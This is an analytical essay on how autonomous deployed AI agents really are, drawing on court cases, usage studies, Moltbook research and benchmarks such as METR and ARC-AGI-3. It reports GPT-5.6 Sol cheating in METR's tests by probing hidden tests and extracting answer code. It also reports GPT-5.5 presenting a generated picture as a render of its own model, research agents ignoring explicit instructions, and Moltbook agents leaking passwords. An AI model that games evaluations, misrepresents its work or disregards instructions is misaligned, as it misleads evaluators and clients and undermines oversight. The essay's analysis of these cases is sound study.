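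Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, holding that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had negligently misled Moffatt and awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

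Critics who worry about shifted blame can fairly cite this as a company trying roughly what they predicted. But the phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's interpretation, and he noted that Air Canada had not explained why it should escape liability. The attempt also failed, and although one small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, it gives companies little reason to try the same argument.

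The word "agent" did not help Air Canada either. If the chatbot had been its agent, in the sense of a representative, the airline would generally have been responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot produced its answer, and Air Canada gave him no information about it. Moffatt would presumably have won against a rule-based script as well. He relied on false information that the airline could have checked, so a case in which a tool loop took an action nobody had foreseen might be harder.

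### From a few cases to the whole market

Regulators choose cases where the evidence is strong and the losses are large, so we cannot estimate from four cases how common false labelling is. The cases do show that it happens, and Presto's own disclosures make it almost certain that at least one claim of automation was false. The cases have not established deliberate fraud. Prosecutors allege it against Saniger, but neither the Presto order nor the two consumer settlements required anyone to admit it.

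Cases like the SEC's against Presto also can't show that no product deserves to be called an agent. The SEC compared Presto's system with what Presto had promised and had no reason to examine other companies' software. Gartner's count can't show this either, because Gartner classed about 130 vendors as genuine.

It would be just as wrong to infer from the fakes that genuine agents must exist. Merchants once sold narwhal tusks as unicorn horns, and exposing the fraud did not prove that real unicorn horns existed.

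## Observation of deployed systems: how much people still do

Presto's investors could not see the workers who typed in the orders, and a company that installs a genuine AI agent may be just as unsure how much of the work its own staff still do. Researchers have begun to study this by interviewing the engineers who build these systems, analyzing logs of their use and collecting posts from a forum where agents write to one another. They mostly measure operational autonomy, which even the shop's refund script has plenty of, so their measurements bear on only part of the dispute.

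### Agents in production

Companies seldom publish how their agents work, so for *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed and surveyed people who build them. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and 6 with a pilot that served real users. Their online survey drew 306 valid responses, and they based their main results on the 86 that described a production or pilot system.

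Most of these systems take few steps on their own. Of the sixty respondents who said how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes, 68 percent said ten at most, and 47 percent said fewer than five.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, for example, helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order of the stages. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage), with strict checks on the results.

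Under Anthropic's definition, those 16 systems are mostly workflows that their builders call agents, though some stages may contain a small tool loop. This supports the claim that agents in ordinary commercial use are mostly scripted.

The evidence gives less support to the suspicion that companies script their agents because the models can do nothing else. The teams said they restricted their systems to keep them reliable. One agent that helps engineers with software failures can only write reports for them and cannot change the live system. Research prototypes ran for substantially more steps. A limit of ten steps reflects what a company allows, which may be less than the model can do.

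The step count is also weak evidence of who chose the steps, because a tool loop that stops for approval after four steps may have chosen all four. The 16 cases out of 20 are therefore better evidence that agents are scripted than the 68 percent, which is more relevant to arguments about supervision.

Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as estimates for all agents. They found interviewees through their professional networks and advertised the survey at events for people who build agents. These people may build more ambitious systems than the average customer gets, in which case fixed workflows would be even more common in the market than the study found. But companies with unusually autonomous systems may have refused to talk. The interviewers relied on what developers told them and did not inspect the systems, and several teams were using models that have since been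 replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

### Logs from a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works much more like the tool loop. A user describes a task, and the model reads files, edits code and runs commands, choosing the order as it goes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long it worked on each turn, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

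Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and that figure barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Both numbers are easy to misuse. A vendor could advertise an agent that works alone for 45 minutes, and a skeptic could reply that it lasts 45 seconds before it needs a human. But some short turns ended because Claude had finished a small job, and the long ones include time spent on a slow approach that a better model might have avoided. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy for reasons like these.

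By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action, but users can switch to automatic approval. In the logs, people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. However, the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes they missed.

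Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. A rule-based script can also stop and ask, but only at points its programmer foresaw. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the pattern is evidence of a trained tendency that varies with the task. It does not show that Claude Code asked at the right moments.

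Anthropic argues that people give the models less freedom than they could handle. It points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. It also reports that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic sells the product and would benefit if customers believed it, and staff at an AI company are unusually skilled and motivated to keep trying.

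The study also examined 998,481 individual tool calls from other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. Claude classified 73 percent of the calls as coming from systems with a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent as irreversible actions. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67 percent of calls) than on simple ones (87 percent). These figures give more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents, and omit any later review outside the data Anthropic can see.

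Claude also rated the autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. Some of the highest averages went to routine system health checks (8.0) and automatic meeting reminders (7.6), which ordinary scripts have handled for decades. Making a restaurant reservation for someone scored only 3 or 4, although it could easily require more choices. The rating is a reasonable measure of whether someone is giving instructions at the time, but a poor measure of initiative.

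### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) comes closer to measuring who chooses the steps. Researchers used a model to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and when the job was finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

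On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions. Each user message set off around ten actions, and sometimes over a hundred.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that such agents only follow steps people wrote. The user did not specify most of the commands, and no programmer at Anthropic could have listed them before seeing the user's files. The model even made about 30 percent of the planning decisions. But the result fits the view that people supply the purpose. Someone opened each session to get something done, and typically gave further instructions about three times.

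The percentages depend on what the model counted as a decision. Choosing to build a payroll system matters more than choosing a file name, but a simple count gives them equal weight. So a few planning decisions by the user may have determined most of what happened, or one bad choice by Claude may have undone them.

Users who understood their task better delegated more to Claude, and their sessions succeeded more often. Claude took about five actions per message in sessions with novices and twelve with experts. Claude also rated the users' expertise, based on how well they understood the particular task. If people delegated to agents mainly because they imagined abilities that weren't there, one might expect experts to delegate less. Expert users may write better instructions or attempt different tasks, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they compared sessions that were alike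 on several measures, including the kind of work and its estimated value.

The study's largest omission is non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and no person takes part in the conversation. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Operational autonomy is also likely to be greatest in such use, so the averages provide little information about the most independent systems.

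In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The "led" category includes work done under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is still large enough to be interesting, but an outsider cannot tell how much of it would remain with different raters.

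OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. A task can therefore count as a success for the agent even if a person rescued it along the way, which makes success a poor measure of autonomy, though a fair one of usefulness.

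A single project can combine all of these arrangements. One example is Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. It combined scripted workflows, choices by the model and supervision by one engineer, so neither "autonomous" nor "scripted" describes the whole port.

### A forum for agents

A person is clearly present in a coding session. That was uncertain on Moltbook, a forum that opened to AI agents in late January 2026. People could read it but were not meant to post. Its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent running on its owner's machine and wakes it at regular intervals, called heartbeats, to work through a list of tasks. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, preaching a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it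 "the very early stages of the singularity".

Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the site had left its database open. Roughly 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media reported that people could post directly as any agent. A manifesto might therefore have come from a model running on a schedule, a model whose owner had just told it to write one, or a person who had typed it.

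Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell scheduled posts from prompted ones by their timing. An agent following its scheduled heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts it whenever they choose. Li measured how even the intervals were with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap.

Suppose the gaps between one account's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. Another account's gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 14.5 hours. The mean is also 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.1 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.5. Dividing by the mean makes it fair to compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

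Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous. Of the 9,838 accounts that posted at least five times during the first fourteen days, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this test, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and 29.9 percent were ambiguous. Another 46,094 accounts posted too little to classify, so the autonomous group makes up under 3 percent of all accounts in the data, and the status of most accounts is unknown.

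The finding that attracted the most interest is that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous account. Li searched for the earliest posts about six themes. Accounts with irregular timing were the first to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency. The account behind the first anti-human post had a coefficient of 0.881, in the ambiguous range. The timing of the accounts that first mentioned "my human" and secret languages was inconclusive.

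"No viral phenomenon" therefore means three irregular originators and three unclear ones. Li attributed the anti-human posts to people because their share of all posts fell about sevenfold after a shutdown of the site, reasoning that human effort had sustained the theme. The share of posts about "my human" also fell, almost fourfold, but Li attributed that drop to an interruption in the platform's own suggestions, which included telling agents to share something they had helped their human with. A theme on an agent forum can also fade because its novelty has worn off.

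### What regular timing can show

Applying the same formula to a few imaginary accounts shows where it goes wrong. All of them would normally post about every four hours:

| Account | Gaps between posts | Coefficient | Class under Li's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script posts a fixed text on a timer | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours | 0.02 | Autonomous |
| An owner prompts an agent when in the mood | 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 14.5 hours | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
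| An agent wakes every half hour and posts, at random, one time in eight | Uneven, with a mean of 4 hours | 0.94 | Ambiguous |
| The same timer script runs before and after a 68-hour outage | Fifty of 4 hours and one of 68 | 1.7 | Human-influenced |

The script in the first row makes no decisions, yet it gets the best score for autonomy. This is the main problem with using the method to test skeptics' claims about agents. The method may detect whether a person triggered a post, but it cannot distinguish a model that chose what to write from a script that posted the same sentence on a timer.

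The third row shows that being free to choose whether to post can make an agent look less autonomous. If an agent wakes on a strict schedule and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of the last time, the coefficient is the square root of 1 − *p*. To get below 0.5, the agent has to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. One that reads the forum and usually decides it has nothing to add will look ambiguous. If its posts also come in bursts, perhaps because several interesting threads appear at once, the coefficient can exceed 1.0 without any human involvement.

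This matters because Li assumes that agents wake at intervals of four hours or more. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that OpenClaw's default heartbeat was 30 minutes and that Moltbook instructed agents to check in at the same interval. An agent that wakes 48 times a day has many more chances to stay silent. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of individual Moltbook agents, gives other, more mundane reasons for uneven timing: another agent mentions the account, the site limits its requests, the owner runs out of paid usage, or a laptop shuts down. It concludes that irregular timing cannot prove that a person was posting, although strict regularity can prove automation.

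*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's finding that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. This suggests that people triggered many of the posts, but activity would also peak then if the agents ran on computers that their owners switched off at night.

Li knew that timing alone was not enough and looked for independent support. Regular timing had no significant association with promotional language and other signs in the posts, or with features of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li interprets this as evidence that timing, post content and account features capture different aspects of human influence, which is possible, since an owner can set an agent to advertise a token every four hours. But the same result would also appear if irregular timing had little to do with human influence, and Li had no set of posts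 known to be human-prompted that could decide between the two explanations.

That left the shutdown as the main check. Moltbook went offline on January 31 after the security breach and came back on February 3. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li argues that people who prompted their agents by hand came back first. This may be right, since someone who uses a site every day notices when it returns. But the restart had cancelled every account's login credentials, so even a fully autonomous agent needed its owner to reconnect it. Li says this in one place, but elsewhere says the regular agents needed no reconfiguration and returned before the human operators. The shutdown cannot confirm the method if either order of return would count in its favor.

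The long gap may also have distorted the measure. Li puts the outage at about 44 hours, but the start and end times in the same paper are about 68 hours apart. The last row of the table shows that one such gap can make a perfectly regular script look human-influenced (with a 44-hour gap, the coefficient would still be about 1.2). Li describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. If it stayed in, accounts that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would tend to look irregular whoever was posting, which could explain much of the 87.7 percent. It might also help explain why Li found a much higher share of autonomous accounts in short periods after the restart (between 39 and 48 percent) than over the whole fourteen days.

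None of this makes the original headlines accurate. People could post as agents, and an investigator traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. Some of the activity was crude automation on somebody's behalf. Four accounts wrote about 32 percent of the comments in the early data, nearly all on one day, and when two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes these accounts to a single operator with a script. It would be equally accurate to call them human-driven or automated, but readers could not tell from either label whether a model chose anything. It is still unclear how many of the other accounts acted without prompts, and Li's figure of 15.3 percent is not a reliable estimate.

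Human prompting is also weaker evidence against autonomy than it seems. If an owner tells an agent to post about consciousness, the owner has chosen the topic and the moment, but the model still composes the post and may go on to answer strangers whose messages the owner never reads. Such posts are weak evidence of the spontaneous self-awareness claimed in the news, but the owner did not script them.

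### Files that people wrote

Even an agent that nobody prompts works from human instructions. OpenClaw agents read several text files when they start, including one called SOUL.md, which describes their personality and limits. In *When Agents Talk*, a security study of Moltbook, 10a Labs (2026) argues that the agents are therefore closer to directed personas than to independent actors. Experiments and observation give some idea of how much these files determine what the agents do.

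Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week and changed one part of the set-up at a time. Each agent ran about 400 times on a timer. Four used the same model with different SOUL.md files. One of these, instructed to speak rarely but with certainty, averaged 9 words per message, while another, designed to explain things, averaged 261. A third, written to be argumentative, used phrases of disagreement about ten times as often per sentence as the quiet one.

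Changing the model had a smaller but considerable effect. Four agents with different models and otherwise identical set-ups averaged between 96 and 216 words. Each condition had only one agent, so some of these differences could be due to what each agent happened to read. The study measured length, phrasing and choice of community. It shows that an owner can control an agent's manner with a short text file, but that is far less control than writing its messages.

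(Wilson and colleagues stopped their agents from editing their own SOUL.md files. Where owners have allowed it, some agents' personalities have drifted.)

The agents also got instructions from Moltbook itself. At each heartbeat they fetched a checklist from the site's server and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to these instructions over 40 days and compared them with the agents' behavior. Hard limits, such as caps on posting, changed behavior at once. Daily posts halved when the operators redesigned the checklist at the start of March. Mild advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until the operators made it an explicit step.

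This is some of the best support for the scripted view in the Moltbook literature. A few people editing a text file caused part of what looked like a society's changing habits. The evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons on a site where much else was changing, but the agents' immediate response to a new limit is hard to explain otherwise. The checklist determined what kinds of action the agents took and how often, but not what they wrote or which of thousands of posts they chose when told to comment.

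Other results suggest that the instructions had less influence on content. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' posts and comments with the descriptions in their profiles, using a threshold for similarity in meaning that only 5 percent of randomly matched pairs would pass. The threshold was passed by 5.83 percent of posts, barely more than chance, and 11.03 percent of comments. The average similarity also fell over an agent's first week.

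An agent could neglect its public profile and still closely follow its SOUL.md file, which is separate, so the figure alone doesn't show that the agents had departed from their owners' plans. Feng and colleagues' data also include standardized messages for creating a digital token, 356,389 of them on a single day, which would match hardly any agent's stated interests. If agents with detailed profiles sent many of them, the messages would lower the figure, which would then reflect another set of instructions more than independence.

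The evidence on whether agents learn from one another is also mixed. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after a popular post and drifted further from their profiles. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that individual agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. They suggest that how an agent's behavior develops depends on its underlying model or its initial prompt. The model's tendencies come from training. No Moltbook user chose them, and the model's developers probably could not have predicted them post by post.

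10a Labs calls the result "delegated agency", meaning that people write the instructions and software carries them out among other agents in ways that no single person controls. This is a better description than "autonomous" or "scripted", though it makes blame harder to assign. Brach and colleagues found that agents had posted passwords and access keys on Moltbook, where anyone could read them. An owner may have given the agent access to a password, the site's checklist included an instruction to take part, and the model generated the sentence that revealed it. The time of the post does not show who was responsible.

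## Controlled tests: task length, novelty and the share of the harness

On Moltbook, outsiders could rarely tell what instructions an owner had given an agent, or whether an agent had written a particular post. Researchers who run a controlled test know both, because they write the instructions, choose the tools and record each step. If an agent completes a task for which nobody prepared the steps, the claim that agents follow a script is false for that agent on that task.

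### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The best-known test measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, though for some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate. An agent then attempts more than a hundred tasks, six times each.

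Next, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. If *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

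where *a* and *b* come from the data, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, so that the odds are even.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, so they halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are therefore even at two hours, the agent's 50 percent horizon, although the test contained no two-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is only half an hour.

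A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon measures something different from the turn lengths in Claude Code's logs. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

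For the claim about scripts, METR's procedure matters more than the final number. METR adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks and then runs the test on a separate, larger set. The same harness has to work for all of these tasks, so it can't contain the steps for each one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributed the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that recovers from its own mistake is responding to something that did not exist before the run.

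The models have been trained on enormous amounts of code, and probably trained to make similar repairs, so the tasks may be less novel than they look. But the scores can't be a product of users' imagination, because a humanlike tone doesn't help an agent pass an automatic check.

### The longest horizons

The estimates have risen quickly:

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
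| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one working week |

METR's time-horizon estimates are not a consistent series, because METR has changed both its tasks and its method. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about 3 hours. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that stops the fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent. Before the correction, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours.

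A more serious problem is that the suite was running short of tasks the models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that it has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein, also of METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

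A small calculation shows why the estimates become unstable. If a stronger agent succeeded on 89 percent of four-hour tasks and 80 percent of eight-hour tasks, the longest available, its odds of success would halve from 8:1 to 4:1 as task length doubled. At that rate, they would be even at 32 hours. If it instead succeeded on 86 percent of the eight-hour tasks, a difference of about two runs in thirty, its odds would fall only to 6:1 and would not be even until about 600 hours. METR's actual fit uses every task and is steadier, but METR still considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with that task suite.

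In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge in the second half of the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The table's value for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information. That figure is rounded and secondhand, and the human completion times for the added tasks are estimates. In January, Cotra had expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours.

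Some critics think METR's tests are misleading. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. METR accepts much of the first objection, since its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and agents do worse on messy tasks or when a person judges the whole result. This is a good reason not to conclude that an agent with a 12-hour horizon could replace an employee for a day and a half. The objections matter much less to whether agents just follow scripts, because an agent can order its own steps even if the human times are unreliable.

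### Three readings of one model

The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on what counted as success. METR (2026) tested the model in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
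|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. On other evidence, including scores that OpenAI supplied, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

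The runs that METR marked as failures are some of the best evidence against the claim about scripts. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Nobody at METR wrote those steps, and METR wanted agents to solve the tasks without them. An agent can therefore fail a test of ability while showing a good deal of open-ended behavior, meaning that it chooses steps nobody assigned.

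The model had to find the loophole during the run, because a general habit of looking for loopholes doesn't specify which one a new task contains. A skeptic could plausibly argue that the model acquired that habit in training, where an automatic answer checker may have rewarded similar tricks. According to METR, the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

The model was apparently still trying to get a good score on the task METR had given it, so none of this shows that it had goals of its own.

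### Games without instructions

Unlike METR's tasks, the small turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve the game and carries forward any notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compresses long conversations so the model can continue to use its earlier work.

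The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The full results are:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

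The most telling result in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is that the model scored 34 points more in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. TNW also corrects a comparison it had helped to spread, between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The lower score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison changed both the model and the harness.

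TNW's headline goes too far, though. Preserved reasoning and compression are general features that contain no rules for any particular game. The model also made a large difference, since Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent with the same harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compression tripled Sol's score in July. If Sol started from that 7.8 percent, it rose to about 23 percent, still far below Astra's score.

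A refund clerk with the full case file would resolve more cases than one who could keep only a few handwritten notes between phone calls, but people would still say that the clerk resolved them. Dividing the credit between clerk and file by percentages would be pointless, because the file is useless without a clerk who can use it, and a good clerk gets more out of it than a bad one.

The gap does support Timaite and Castelle's warning about attributing flexibility to the model alone. The same model can be mediocre or nearly perfect at these games depending on what the harness preserves, so a buyer who sees a score for "Astra" needs to know which harness produced it. The Strands Agents developers, who make an open-source toolkit for building agents, claim an even larger gap for Claude Opus 5, which they say scored 99.95 percent on their harness against an official 30.16 percent. They are describing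 their own product, and if they adjusted the harness to the games, people may have solved part of the puzzles.

ARC Prize tested the adapter's preserved reasoning and compression together, so its results cannot show which feature mattered more. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have had little reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised its score by over 60 points. Perhaps most of the gain came from a fuller record of the conversation, or perhaps the model was reasoning in its visible replies. It is also unclear why, in the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Testing each feature separately would answer some of these questions.

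The records of play reveal more than the scores about whether Astra was following a script. Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded part of a plan for moving two mechanisms. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. These programs are scripts, but the model wrote them during the run in response to rules it had just discovered, which is close to the opposite of what skeptics mean by a scripted system.

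In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median person who completed them, so blind trial and error is unlikely to explain its success.

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. It lists "goal-setting" among the abilities tested, but Astra worked out goals that the games' designers had already set.

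### Research nobody had published

Open-ended work, which has no fixed measure of success, is harder to test because somebody has to judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The findings were not on the web, so the agents could not look them up. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the subject well, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

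The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for running the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The logs show that the two agents chose their own steps but made poor choices. They proposed research directions that closely resembled those of the original authors, then dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also used other AI tools to review their papers. These reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Each agent finished with time to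 spare and more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how many pages to write. This counts against the view that agents only carry out what people have written down, but it isn't good evidence of initiative, since distracted people also ignore instructions.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures, so OpenClaw was probably not the main cause. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, one of them gave the agent's paper 3 out of 4 for originality.

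METR's November update reports similar results for more recent models. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who helped lead the study of unpublished papers, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

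These failures count against vendors who promise that agents have good judgment, but they are weak evidence that agents only follow scripts, because an agent can improvise for six days and still produce a bad paper.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a wider range of work, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, uses a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4 percent agreement.

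When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder reports 16.1). The best rate rose about sixfold in less than a year, but Fable 5 still failed roughly 200 of the 240 projects. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

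The harness improved along with the models. Agents could use ordinary desktop programs and had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticized each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out, and the Center for AI Safety found that this criticism helped. Some of the increase may therefore come from the new harness, but we can't tell how much from the published rates.

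In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not come from the 3D model. Nobody had scripted this shortcut, which resembles GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have overrated the work. An automated judge overrated the newer models, putting GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent.

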